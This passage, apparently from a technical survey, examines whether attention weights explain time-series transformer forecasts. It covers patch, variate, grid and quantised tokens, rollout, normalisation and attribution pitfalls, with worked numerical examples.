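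Two other checks from the same paper are useful for any attention model. The first retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much the weights vary by chance, and they varied a lot for hospital notes of patients without diabetes. The second replaced the learned weights with equal ones to test whether the model needed learned attention. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped that dataset from the later tests.

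They conceded that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to produce different weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support.

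### What carries over to multi-layer transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, in which tokens attend to each other, might behave differently from the models they tested. Their numerical results therefore don't carry over to time-series transformers, but several of the arguments do.

The argument about mixing applies directly to measurements, and *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) makes it for both recurrent networks and transformers. But the mixing is incomplete. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured it in BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. A token's contribution to its own vector shrank with depth but usually remained the largest.

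Brunner and colleagues' proof that different attention weights can produce the same output also applies to time series. Suppose a head attends to *n* tokens whose value vectors contain *d* numbers each. A change to one row of weights leaves the head's output the same if it satisfies *d* equations, one for each number in the output. One more equation keeps the sum of the weights at one. With more than *d* + 1 tokens, at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent changes satisfy all these equations. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change never makes one negative. A forecaster with 168 hourly tokens and value vectors of length 16 would have at least 151 such independent changes in every row.

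Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak on the token that marks the boundary between two passages. The remaining weights can be negative, so they are no longer a set of shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as shares.

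An objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's applies here. The proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but the model must compute its weights from queries and keys and may be unable to produce those alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises Brunner and colleagues for largely ignoring the length of the key vectors, and uses that length to narrow down the possible weights.

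Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounts for it by scoring a token by the length of αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices. BERT's boundary token often gets a very large weight but contributes little, because its vector tends to be short when the weight is large (rank correlation −0.69). *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar bias in GPT-2, another language model, where tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors.

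According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers used to read attention maps as explanations but now use them to form hypotheses, which they then have to test by intervening in the model. Attention maps in time-series models need the same testing, and measurements raise additional problems that words don't.

### What a single reading means

A reader can learn something about a film review from the word "waste" alone. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, models that attended directly to words without context sorted questions by topic with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the recurrent version. A person who sees "waste" highlighted can also judge immediately whether it is a sensible reason for a negative verdict.

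A single reading, such as 5.2, means little by itself. The series 3, 5, 8 and the series 8, 5, 3 contain the same numbers, but one is rising and the other is falling. If a heat map highlights the 8 in the first series, the important feature could be its height, the jump from 5, or its position at the end. The attention weight doesn't show which. One response is to group consecutive readings into patch tokens.

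Neighbouring readings are also nearly equal in many series, because temperature or demand changes little from one minute to the next. Suppose each token's value is its reading, and a head puts a total weight of 0.6 on two neighbours with readings 1.00 and 1.01. The other tokens hold the remaining 0.4 and stay the same throughout.

| | Weight on 1.00 | Weight on 1.01 | Contribution of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
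| Original weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.01 = 0.601 |
| Swapped weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.01 = 0.605 |

The dark and pale cells in the heat map trade places, but the output changes by only 0.004. This is a practical case of Brunner and colleagues' result. If the two values were exactly equal, the swap would have no effect, however long the value vectors were. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers* observes that a token's vector is more likely to be a combination of the others in longer texts. In a smooth series, this can happen with just a few tokens.

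Position vectors make neighbours somewhat more distinct in real models than in the example, but which of two adjacent heat-map cells is darker can still be close to arbitrary. The pair's total weight is 0.6 in both rows of the table, so the sum over a stretch of time is safer to interpret than its darkest cell. The example also shows a limit of shuffling tests on time series. If a swap between neighbours leaves the output nearly unchanged, that is evidence against reading the map minute by minute, but the map may still be right about which hours mattered.

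### Magnitude and sign

A word has no natural size, and the numbers in its vector are learned in training. In BERT, the length of f(x) typically stays between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. A measurement has a size and often a sign, and a linear value matrix passes both on to the output, so doubling the reading doubles its contribution.

Suppose again that each token's value is its reading. One token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −3. Their contributions are

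0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.30.

The token with one sixth of the weight moves the output five times as far, and in the opposite direction. A heat map would show that token in a pale shade, although it could represent the sudden drop that a user most needs to know about.

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would correct the ranking, with scores of 0.06 and 0.30. But these scores are lengths, which are never negative, so they would still not show that the two tokens had opposing effects. To see that, the user needs each token's signed contribution to a particular output. A negative reading doesn't necessarily lower the forecast, because a negative number in the value matrix or the output layer reverses its effect.

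### Normalised windows

Many forecasters subtract each lookback window's mean and divide by its standard deviation before passing the window to the transformer, then reverse both steps on the output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists such methods among the responses to distribution shift, a change in the statistics of a series over time.

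After normalisation, a window with the readings 100, 102 and 104 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The readings 10, 10.2 and 10.4 become the same three numbers, so the transformer computes the same attention weights for both windows. The first forecast will still be about ten times as high, because the model restores the level and scale after the transformer, but the heat map doesn't show this difference. Similarly, if all readings in a window rise by 5, the forecast also rises by 5 and no attention weight changes. A classifier that normalises its input usually has no step that restores the level, so it cannot use the level unless it receives it as a separate input.

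Normalisation also connects readings that enter attention as separate tokens. If the last reading is 110 instead of 104, the normalised values are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The first two tokens have changed although their readings have not. Changing one raw reading therefore tests its effect through its own token and through the mean and standard deviation. Changing one token after normalisation tests only the effect through that token. The two experiments can rank the inputs differently, so it needs to be clear whether an attribution scores the raw readings or the normalised values.

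### Removing an input

Jain and Wallace could delete a word because the remaining words still form a text. Deleting one hour from a load series moves every later reading to the wrong time of day, and a PatchTST model built for 336 steps cannot take 335. The experimenter has to replace the deleted reading with another number. Language models often have a marker for an unknown word, like the one Abnar and Zuidema used in their test of rollout, but measurements have no equivalent number, because zero degrees is a real temperature and zero consumption may indicate a power cut.

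The choice also affects gradient methods. According to Zhao and colleagues, integrated gradients on time series usually take zero or the mean of the input samples as the reference. In a normalised window, zero is the window's mean. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the reading and its reference, so a reading that equals its reference scores zero no matter how the model uses it. When a heart trace is missing a beat, the flat stretch may lie close to the reference, and the method would then assign a score near zero to the feature that makes the trace abnormal.

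Replacing a value can also create a new feature. Suppose demand in three consecutive hours is 7.8, 8.0 and 7.9, and the experimenter replaces the 8.0 with the weekly mean of 5, which creates a sharp dip. If the forecast changes, the cause may be the dip rather than the loss of the original reading, since such a dip might never have appeared in the model's training data. Interpolating between the neighbours avoids the dip, but gives 7.85, which removes almost nothing.

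Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero and rescale the others, which needs no replacement value for the measurement. But this removes the token from only one attention layer. In a transformer, the measurement can still reach the output through the residual connection and through other tokens that received information from it in earlier layers.

### Real-valued outputs

Serrano and Smith could count how many attention weights they had to remove to change the predicted class. A load forecast of 31.4 gigawatts has no class to change, and removing almost any weight alters the number slightly. Serrano and Smith warned that for tasks with much larger output spaces, such as translation, a changed decision is too coarse a signal, and that researchers would have to find a threshold for a meaningful change. For load forecasting, that threshold might be an error just large enough to change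 which power stations run.

Class probabilities also compress differences, which most forecasts don't. In the review with "waste", shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of only 0.006. But the prediction was 0.01, and converting the model's internal score into a probability compresses changes near the ends of the scale. If the output rose from 0.01 to 0.016, the internal score rose by about 0.48, which would have moved a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62. A forecaster with a linear output layer would not have compressed the change. Shuffling might therefore appear to matter more in a forecaster than in the classifiers, even if attention played the same part in both.

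Each forecast hour can have its own attribution, so a complete explanation of a 24-hour forecast from 168 past hours of one variable has 168 × 24 = 4,032 scores. A heat map with a single row of 168 scores merges 24 explanations, and averaging them can make a past hour that matters only for the evening peak look unimportant.

The more outputs a model has, the harder it may be to find different attention weights that produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights affected question answering over news articles, the most open-ended task, more than yes-or-no classification. Alternative weights for a 24-number forecast would have to preserve all 24 numbers, at least in a model that computes them all from the same weights.

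### Irregular timing

The distance between two words in a text is the number of positions separating them. Kim and colleagues define a time series as data collected at regular intervals, so the number of steps between two measurements also gives the time between them. Hospital measurements are often irregular. Two neighbouring tokens may be five minutes or six hours apart, and a position vector based only on their order is the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add the timestamps to the position information.

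Uneven sampling distorts the heat map even if the model receives the correct times. Suppose a patient has one heart-rate reading at 8 am and twelve between noon and 1 pm, and a head's query matches all thirteen keys equally well. The softmax gives each reading a weight of 1/13, or about 0.077. The map is even across tokens, but the hour after noon gets 92% of the attention because it has more readings. Staff may also measure more often when a patient gets worse, so the model can learn from the timing itself, and a reading's attention score doesn't separate the recorded value from the fact that someone took a measurement.

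### Patterns in frequency

All the scores so far apply to a moment or a stretch of time, but some patterns have no such location. The difference between a wave that repeats ten times a second and one that repeats twelve times may be spread evenly across a recording, and no single reading reveals either frequency.

*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two classes that have the same important time regions but different frequencies. A map over time marks the same regions for both classes, so it cannot show what distinguishes them. The paper's real examples are sleep stages, which are defined by frequency ranges in the brain's electrical activity, and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder with different frequencies from a normal heartbeat.

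The SpectralX method splits the series into short overlapping windows and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each one. It alters some of these values, converts the result back into an ordinary series, and records how the classifier's output changes. Each score therefore applies to a frequency band at a certain time, and the method works with any classifier, whether or not it uses attention.

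Chung and colleagues compared explanations that score time alone with explanations that score both time and frequency, using nine datasets and three classifiers. Adding frequency raised average faithfulness from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME, a common method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. It lowered the average from 0.131 to 0.128 for KernelSHAP, a related method, and raised it from 0.147 to 0.154 for whichever of their own methods did best in the frequency version. The standard deviations across classifiers were as high as 0.08, so these averages don't establish a general advantage. The case for frequency scores is stronger for data such as sleep recordings, where experts define the classes partly by frequency.

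## What does a score refer to under each kind of input token?

The electricity data from the first section form a table of 672 cells, with four variables at each of 168 hours. An attention matrix yields 168 scores if each token holds one hour, and four if each token holds one variable. Scoring individual cells requires information that the attention matrix doesn't contain, and which information is missing depends on how the model divides the table into tokens.

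### Point tokens

When a point token holds all the variables at one time step, the embedding multiplies each reading by a learned vector for its variable and adds up the results:

zₜ = xₜ,₁w₁ + xₜ,₂w₂ + … + xₜ,ᴅwᴅ

Attention works on the sum zₜ, so a weight of 0.3 on 6 pm covers everything recorded at that hour.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *iTransformer* that tokens of this kind may lead to "meaningless attention maps", because each token combines different physical quantities and some variables react to an event later than others. For example, if a cold front lowers the temperature at 4 pm and demand responds at 6 pm, the temperature drop and the response are in different tokens.

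*DLFormer* (Kim, Kim and Sim, 2024) avoids the mixing by giving each variable at each past step its own token, so the attention scores already form a full table. But the attention matrix is much larger. Seven variables over 24 steps make 168 tokens and 28,224 weights per head, compared with 576 weights for 24 ordinary point tokens. Kim, Kim and Sim limited their forecasting tests to between 3 and 24 past steps because of their computing resources.

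Even here a score doesn't belong strictly to one cell, because six encoder layers mix the tokens before the model computes the weights that *DLFormer* reports. The published scores come from the row for the last future step and are averaged over all samples, so they describe a typical forecast rather than a particular one. In a test on roadside air quality, the model gave high scores to benzene and nitrogen oxides when forecasting carbon monoxide. Kim, Kim and Sim cite research on traffic and combustion that links these gases, which makes the scores plausible, but the model could have produced them without relying on nitrogen oxides for its forecast.

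### Patch tokens

PatchTST passes each variable through the transformer separately, using the same parameters for all of them. The forecast for one variable therefore can't depend on any other, so the other variables' attributions for that forecast are exactly zero. Nie and colleagues also tested a variant whose patches contain all the variables. Its attention scores can't distinguish between the variables or the time steps within a patch.

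In the version with 336 past steps, each patch has 16 steps and starts 8 steps after the one before. The model first adds eight copies of the last reading to the end of the series, which gives

N = ⌊(336 − 16) / 8⌋ + 2 = 42 patches.

Patch 1 covers steps 1 to 16, patch 2 covers steps 9 to 24, and patch 42 covers steps 329 to 336 plus the eight copies. Only steps 1 to 8 lie in a single patch.

Suppose patch 1 scores 0.30 and patch 2 scores 0.10. Step 12 lies in both. If the user spreads each patch's score evenly over its 16 steps, step 12 gets

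0.30/16 + 0.10/16 = 0.01875 + 0.00625 = 0.025.

The step scores then add up to the same total as the patch scores. Averaging the two patch scores instead gives step 12 a score of 0.20. The scores of the eight steps that share these two patches would total 1.6, although the scores of all 42 patches total 1.

Dividing the averages by eight brings step 12 back to 0.025, but the two methods still give different scores at the edges. Steps 1 to 8 get 0.019 from even spreading and 0.0375 from the rescaled average. Even spreading gives these steps lower scores because they lie in only one patch. Averaging corrects for this, but its scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the total.

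The padding causes a larger distortion at the other end. If all 42 patches had the same score, even spreading would give most steps 0.003 and the last step 0.015, because the last step's value fills nine of the 16 places in the last patch. The heat map would have a dark final cell even though attention was flat. Readers expect the latest reading to matter most, so they are unlikely to suspect an artefact. Converting a flat set of patch scores in the same way provides a baseline that reveals the artefact.

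The choice between spreading and averaging matters more when tokens cover stretches of different lengths. *TSRM* (Leppich, Stenger and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecaster whose tokens cover anything from about three readings to more than half the series. Its heat map gives each reading the average weight of the tokens that cover it. Suppose a token covering 3 readings and a token covering 48 both have a weight of 0.2. Averaging counts both as 0.2 at each reading they cover, while spreading the weight evenly gives each reading 0.067 from the short token and 0.004 from the long one. Leppich and colleagues caution that their example map "cannot be taken as evidence of true explainability".

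Neither method can show which time steps within a patch produced its score. In the example, the second half of patch 1 looks darker than the first half (0.025 against 0.019) only because it also lies in patch 2. A spike at step 3 could still have been the whole reason for patch 1's score.

No method that uses only attention can identify which readings within a patch affect the forecast. For example, two models with non-overlapping patches could be identical except that one embeds only the first reading of each patch and the other only the last. On a series that stays level within each patch, they would produce the same token vectors, attention matrices and forecast. An attention-based method would therefore give both models the same explanation, even though changing the first reading of a patch would alter only the first model's forecast.

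### Variate tokens

The iTransformer uses variate tokens. *EMAformer* writes their embedding as E = XᵀW + b, where the same matrix W converts each variable's window into a vector. For the 61 solar-plant variables in *Uncertainty-Aware Joint Generative Modeling of Fault Event Sequences and Sensor Time Series* (2026), the attention matrix would be 61 by 61 whether the window lasted a day or a month.

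This design has an advantage over PatchTST for attribution. The equations in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) show that each variable's forecast comes from that variable's own final vector, so a user who wants to explain the demand forecast can start from demand's row. But the same vector produces the whole horizon, so the row is the same for the 3 am forecast and the 6 pm one. The row also has no entries for past hours, so a weight of 0.4 on temperature might reflect last night's frost or the warm spell a week ago.

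Demand's attention weight on itself, shown on the diagonal, doesn't include the information that reaches the forecast through the residual connection, so a pale diagonal doesn't mean that demand's own past was unimportant.

### Is a variable-by-variable map a map of correlation?

Such a map has the same variables along both axes, so it looks like a correlation matrix, and several papers describe it in terms of correlations. *Quantum Neural Network Architectures for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the iTransformer as capturing correlations "in an interpretable way", citing the original paper.

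Unlike a correlation, an attention weight is never negative, can differ between the two directions, and depends on all the variables in its row rather than only the two it relates. Suppose the weights in demand's row are 0.5 for humidity and 0.5 for pressure. If the operator adds a second humidity sensor with identical readings, all three weights become 0.33, although the original correlations haven't changed.

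The difference starts before the softmax. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the normalised windows of two variables, each with T readings. Their correlation is xᵢᵀxⱼ / T. In the first layer, leaving out constant terms, the product of the query for *i* and the key for *j* is proportional to

xᵢᵀMxⱼ, with M = W W_Q W_Kᵀ Wᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. This would rank pairs by correlation if M were a multiple of the identity matrix, which pairs each reading with the simultaneous reading of the other variable and counts all times equally. Training has no reason to produce that matrix. If the keys are shorter than the window it is impossible, because with 96 readings and keys of length 16, M can compare the windows on at most 16 features.

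The series A = (1, 0, −1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, −1) have zero correlation, but B repeats A one step later. A matrix M that pairs each reading of A with the next reading of B gives a product of 2, the same as the dot product of A with itself. Since A's past helps to predict B, a good forecasting model might well learn such a matrix, and its attention map would then be useful because it differs from correlation.

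Part of the attention map may not depend on the current readings. *EMAformer* gives each variable a learned vector that encodes its identity. When such a vector is part of the token, it contributes to every query and key, so two variables can have a high weight between them whatever their readings.

The evidence that attention scores reflect correlations between variables is thin. The iTransformer paper compares attention maps with correlation matrices on data from solar plants, where correlations in the lookback window differ from those in the future. The map from a deep layer resembled the future correlations, even though the model hadn't seen the future data. But tokens in a deep layer already contain information from other variables, so the score between two plants no longer compares just those two plants.

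A correlation matrix and an attention map can look alike even if they differ on most individual pairs of variables. *Revisiting Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, 2024) notes that most datasets list similar variables next to each other. Both can therefore show dark blocks along the diagonal. A better test would compare them pair by pair over many windows, leaving out the diagonal.

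Wu describes attention between variables as modelling their correlations, but concedes that the learned features it compares have no physical interpretation. His alternative, FSatten, computes queries and keys from the strength of each frequency in a variable's window, multiplied by learned factors. A high query-key product is then easier to interpret, because it means that the two variables share frequencies the model has learned to emphasise. It still isn't a correlation, because FSatten discards the phase, or timing, of each wave. A variable that peaks at noon and one that peaks at midnight can have identical frequency strengths and a correlation of −1.

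A causal reading has even less support. Two neighbouring solar plants get the same sun and clouds, so one plant's history can help forecast the other's output. A high weight between them may show that the model passes this information along, but covering the panels at one plant would not change production at the other. The map's entries give only the direction in which information moves inside the model, so its asymmetry is not evidence that one plant affects the other.

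### Grids of patches and variables

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging 2D Information for Long-term Time Series Forecasting with Vanilla Transformers*, propose GridTST, which keeps both the time and variable dimensions. Each token holds one patch of one variable. Horizontal attention relates the patches of a single variable, and vertical attention relates the variables at a single patch position. With 21 weather variables and 42 patches, each head has 21 attention matrices of 42 by 42 in a horizontal layer and 42 matrices of 21 by 21 in a vertical layer.

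No single matrix links last week's temperature to today's demand, so the user has to combine them. Cheng and colleagues got the best forecasts by applying vertical attention first. In an invented case with two variables and two patches, demand's latest patch has a horizontal weight of 0.7 on its earlier patch and 0.3 on itself. In the earlier patch, demand's vertical row gives 0.2 to demand and 0.8 to temperature. In the latest patch it gives 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying along each route gives

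- earlier demand: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- earlier temperature: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- latest demand: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- latest temperature: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The four scores add up to 1 and cover every combination of patch and variable, but they have the same weaknesses as rollout. Giving the residual connection a weight of one half in each layer changes them to 0.21, 0.14, 0.62 and 0.03, which moves the top score from earlier temperature to latest demand. The scores also depend on the order of the layers. If horizontal attention came first, the route from earlier temperature would use temperature's horizontal weights instead of demand's.

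### Values turned into a vocabulary

The first version of Chronos, a pretrained forecaster that Amazon researchers released in 2024, handles numbers as a language model handles words. It rescales a series, assigns each value to one of a fixed set of bins, and looks up a learned vector for that bin. Chronos processes one series at a time, so each token represents a single reading and an attention score can refer directly to a time step.

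The difficulty is that values are rounded into bins. Suppose one bin covers scaled values from 0.75 to 1.25. Raising a value from 1.10 to 1.20 leaves the token, and so the forecast, unchanged, while raising it from 1.24 to 1.26 changes the token. The derivative of the forecast with respect to the value is therefore zero everywhere except at the bin edges, where it doesn't exist. Multiplying each reading by its gradient would give scores of zero.

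The gradient with respect to the token's vector does exist, and multiplying it elementwise by the vector and summing gives one score per reading, as it does for words. Alternatively, the experimenter can move a reading into another bin and run the model again. The scale depends on the whole window, so a large change to one raw reading can push other readings into different bins. The experimenter should therefore hold the scale fixed or report that it changed.

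Chronos also produces its forecast one token at a time. When it forecasts the third future hour, it can attend to its own forecasts for the first two. The attention weights on those two forecasts don't refer to the data until the user traces the forecasts back to the history.

### Events with times and durations

Some records consist of events instead of regular measurements. *Transformers for prompt-level EMA non-response prediction* (Nagesh, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 255 smokers whose phones prompted them several times a day to answer a short questionnaire. The model used the last 5 to 25 prompts to predict whether a person would answer the next one. Each token held the data from one prompt and an encoding of its time, so attention could score prompts but not the individual answers within them.

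A prompt's score may reflect earlier prompts as well. Nagesh and colleagues also built features that summarise the past, including the share of all prompts so far that the person had completed. If the latest token contains this number, a high weight on that token could reflect behaviour from the first day of the study. They found that attaching the time encoding to the data as extra numbers worked better than adding the two together. Keeping them separate also helps with attribution, because each number in the input vector then belongs either to the data or to the time.

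Drawing scores on a timeline can be misleading when events have different durations. Suppose a four-hour drug infusion and a one-minute blood test both score 0.20. If the plot spreads each score evenly over the event's duration, the infusion gets 0.05 per hour and the test gets 12 per hour, so the test appears as a sharp spike beside a faint band. Listing the events with their scores avoids this. Deleting, moving and shortening the infusion are also different experiments, and a single score for the event can't predict the results of all three.

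### Filling in the full table

| Token | Attention relates | What attention alone can't separate | Needed for a score per variable and time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point token with all variables | Time steps | Variables at the same step | Gradients through the embedding |
| Point token with one variable (DLFormer) | Pairs of variable and time step | Nothing in the first layer; later layers mix tokens | Tracing through the earlier layers |
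| Patch token of one variable (PatchTST) | Patches of that variable | Steps within a patch | Gradients through the embedding; other variables score zero |
| Variate token (iTransformer) | Variables | Past steps, and steps of the horizon | Gradients through the embedding, for one chosen future step |
| Grid token (GridTST) | Patches of one variable, or variables in one patch position | Steps within a patch | Combining both directions, then gradients through the embedding |
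| Quantised value (first Chronos) | Time steps of one series | Values in the same bin | Gradients up to the token's vector; there is only one variable |
| Event | Events | The fields of an event, such as type, time and duration | Gradients for each field, and a rule for placing events in time |

Because the embedding is usually a weighted sum of a token's readings, gradients can attribute the output to individual readings, whereas attention scores only apply to whole tokens. If *g* is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to a token's vector, and *w* is the embedding vector that multiplies a reading *x*, then the reading's contribution is x(w · g). For example, if a patch has the normalised readings 1.0, 0.5, −2.0 and 0, and the corresponding values of w · g are 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 and 0.40, the contributions are 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0, which total 0.35. Spreading that total evenly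 would have given each reading 0.0875.

When a reading lies in two overlapping patches, its two contributions add up, so there is no need to choose between spreading and averaging. For a variate token, the same calculation over all T readings fills in the variable's column. The position vector has its own share, which belongs to no reading. If the embedding is a small nonlinear network, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* describes the iTransformer's, the contributions no longer add up exactly, and integrated gradients are a better choice.

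As with integrated gradients, a reading equal to the window's mean scores zero, even though the output in this example is most sensitive to that reading. To score the raw readings, the gradient also has to pass through the calculation of the mean and standard deviation.

One way to combine this with attention is to divide the token's attention score among its readings in proportion to their contributions. With a score of 0.30, the four readings would get 0.086, 0.043, 0.171 and 0. But the result mixes two measures, since differences between tokens come from attention and differences within a token come from gradients. If a token has a high attention weight but hardly affects the forecast, its readings still look important. Ali and colleagues' relevance propagation is more consistent because it carries the same calculation from the output down to each reading. Gradients can also fill the whole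 table without using attention weights as scores, so a mixed table is worth using only if it passes faithfulness tests that the gradient table fails.

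## Which attention designs allow the standard methods and which do not?

Before a user can divide a token's score among its readings, the token needs a score, and some model designs don't readily supply one. Attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices after averaging each with the identity matrix, assumes that

- each layer has one square attention matrix whose rows sum to one;
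- the tokens stay the same from the first layer to the last;
- attention and the residual path contribute equally;
- the output comes from a single token, whose row then holds the scores.

The language model that Abnar and Zuidema used fitted this list well, except that they assumed the equal contribution. Its tokens never changed, and the classifier used only the final vector of a summary token added to each sentence. Many forecasting models have no such token, and some differ from the list in other ways.

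### The equal split and tokens without data

The equal split is doubtful even in models that meet the other conditions. In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) examined DINOv2, a family of image models that multiply each attention output by learned factors before adding it to the residual path. In the largest version tested, which has 24 layers, the rollout matrix averaged over 512 images had a Dobrushin coefficient of 0.0022, so all its rows were nearly the same. If rollout described the model correctly, the image patches would have become almost interchangeable. Yet the patch vectors can still be used to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the patches distinct lies in the parts that rollout omits or simplifies, including the residual weight.

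A user can replace the attention share of one half with a measured value, such as the ratio of the attention output's length to the residual vector's length in each layer. It helps at least to check whether the ranking stays the same when the share changes from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some models also add tokens that hold no data, such as summary tokens, and these can attract a lot of attention. According to Rola, deleting their rows and columns and rescaling the rest creates a different process, whose results don't automatically apply to the full model. A special token may pass on information in the second layer that it received from Tuesday's patch in the first, so it is safer to keep these tokens during the multiplication and leave them out of the final plot. A user who wants a typical map over many windows should compute rollout for each window and then average, because averaging the attention matrices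 first makes them more uniform than the attention for any one input.

Wu's second design, SOatten, does not keep attention rows summing to one. After the softmax, a convolution mixes weights across heads and neighbouring tokens, and a ReLU is applied to the result. A row can then have any non-negative total. Rescaling the row to sum to one restores each token's share of the attention but loses information about how strongly attention contributed.

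### When the output layer uses every token

PatchTST has square matrices and the same patches throughout, but no single row to use, because its output layer flattens all the patch vectors into one list. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) gives the shape of the output matrix, which would be 672 by 96 for 42 patches with vectors of length 16 and a horizon of 96 steps. The forecast for step *h* is

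ŷₕ = bₕ + Σᵢ uᵢₕ · zᵢ

where zᵢ is the final vector of patch *i*, uᵢₕ holds the output weights that connect it to step *h*, and bₕ is a constant. Rollout supplies 42 rows, and the user has to choose a weight cᵢ for each:

score(j) = Σᵢ cᵢRᵢⱼ

In a made-up example with two patches, the rollout rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The output weights have lengths 1 and 3, and the two final vectors contribute 0.6 and −0.2 to the noon forecast.

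| Source of the row weights | Weight of row 1 | Weight of row 2 | Score of patch 1 | Score of patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Length of the output weights | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Size of the contribution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Signed contribution | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.42 | −0.02 |

Equal weights are reasonable when the output layer uses all final vectors equally, as in a model that averages them. Biccari and colleagues' age predictor is such a model, and they scored each measurement by summing its column in the rollout matrix. PatchTST has separate output weights for each patch, so some vectors can matter far more than others. Equal weights also give the same scores for every step of the forecast horizon.

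Weighting by the length of uᵢₕ accounts for the chosen step, but assumes that the final vectors are similar in length and in how well they align with the output weights. This assumption fails for the second patch in the example, which has large output weights but contributes little. Using the contribution uᵢₕ · zᵢ avoids that error, but assumes that each input's share of a vector is also its share of the part that reaches the forecast. A patch might supply 80% of a vector, all of it about the daily rhythm, while the output layer uses only the trend.

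Of the four, the signed contributions are the most defensible, because they depend on the forecast step and sum to the forecast minus its constant term (0.4 here). They still omit everything that rollout omits. A gradient method doesn't require choosing among the four, because the derivative of the forecast with respect to zᵢ is uᵢₕ itself.

Flattened outputs are unlikely to disappear. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) compared ways of combining tokens at the output on eight datasets. What it calls complete aggregation ranked first 72 times, against 10 for partial and 6 for no aggregation. But the margin could be small. On electricity data with a 336-step horizon, the mean squared error was 0.162 with complete aggregation and 0.163 with none, so a design that is easier to explain may lose little accuracy there.

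### Sparse queries and shortened sequences

*Informer* (2020) presents a forecaster for long series that saves computation by calculating full attention only for the dominant queries, those whose attention weights are far from uniform. The other tokens receive a plain average of the values. *TCCT* (2021) describes the saving as logarithmic in the number of queries. For example, with 168 queries, a model that keeps five times the natural logarithm of that number computes 26 of the 168 attention rows.

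The stored matrix omits the other 142 rows, but their weights aren't zero. To apply rollout, the user has to fill each row with the weight 1/168 before averaging over heads, because the heads can select different queries. These rows look flat in a heat map because the model uses uniform weights for them instead of computing full attention, so their flatness is weak evidence that all hours were equally useful to those tokens.

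Informer's encoder also shortens the sequence between layers, an operation called distilling. If 168 tokens become 84, the next attention matrix is 84 by 84 and can't multiply the previous one. A matrix P with 84 rows and 168 columns can bridge the gap:

R = Ã⁽²⁾ P Ã⁽¹⁾

Each row of P divides one token of the shortened sequence into shares, one for each original token it came from. These shares are only approximate, because Informer shortens the sequence by convolution followed by max-pooling, which selects the largest value separately for each dimension of the token's vector. The value in one dimension may come from 5 pm and the value in the next from 6 pm, so no single share for 5 pm is right for the whole token.

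### Weights on lags

The Autoformer, a forecaster from 2021, weights time delays instead of positions. It uses queries and keys to find the delays at which the series best matches itself, shifts the series by those delays, and adds up the shifted copies (*Spatio-Temporal Wind Speed Forecasting using Graph Networks and Novel Transformer Architectures*, 2022). The number of delays it keeps grows logarithmically with the number of time steps (*A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, 2025).

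Suppose a head keeps lags of 24 and 48 hours, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. A bar chart can show these weights accurately by lag, but each weight applies equally to every hour in the window, so neither belongs to a particular hour. If an unusual peak at 6 pm on Tuesday moved the forecast, the lag weights couldn't be used to identify it.

The user can write the weights as a square matrix, with 0.6 along one diagonal and 0.4 along another. The shift is circular, so readings that leave one end of the window re-enter at the other. In a 168-hour window, a lag of 24 hours therefore also links hour 10 with hour 154, six days later. The model uses this link in its calculations, but a reader who sees "24 hours" wouldn't expect it.

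Rollout then fails at the next step. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) gives part of the encoder layer as

SeriesDecomp(Auto-Correlation(X) + X)

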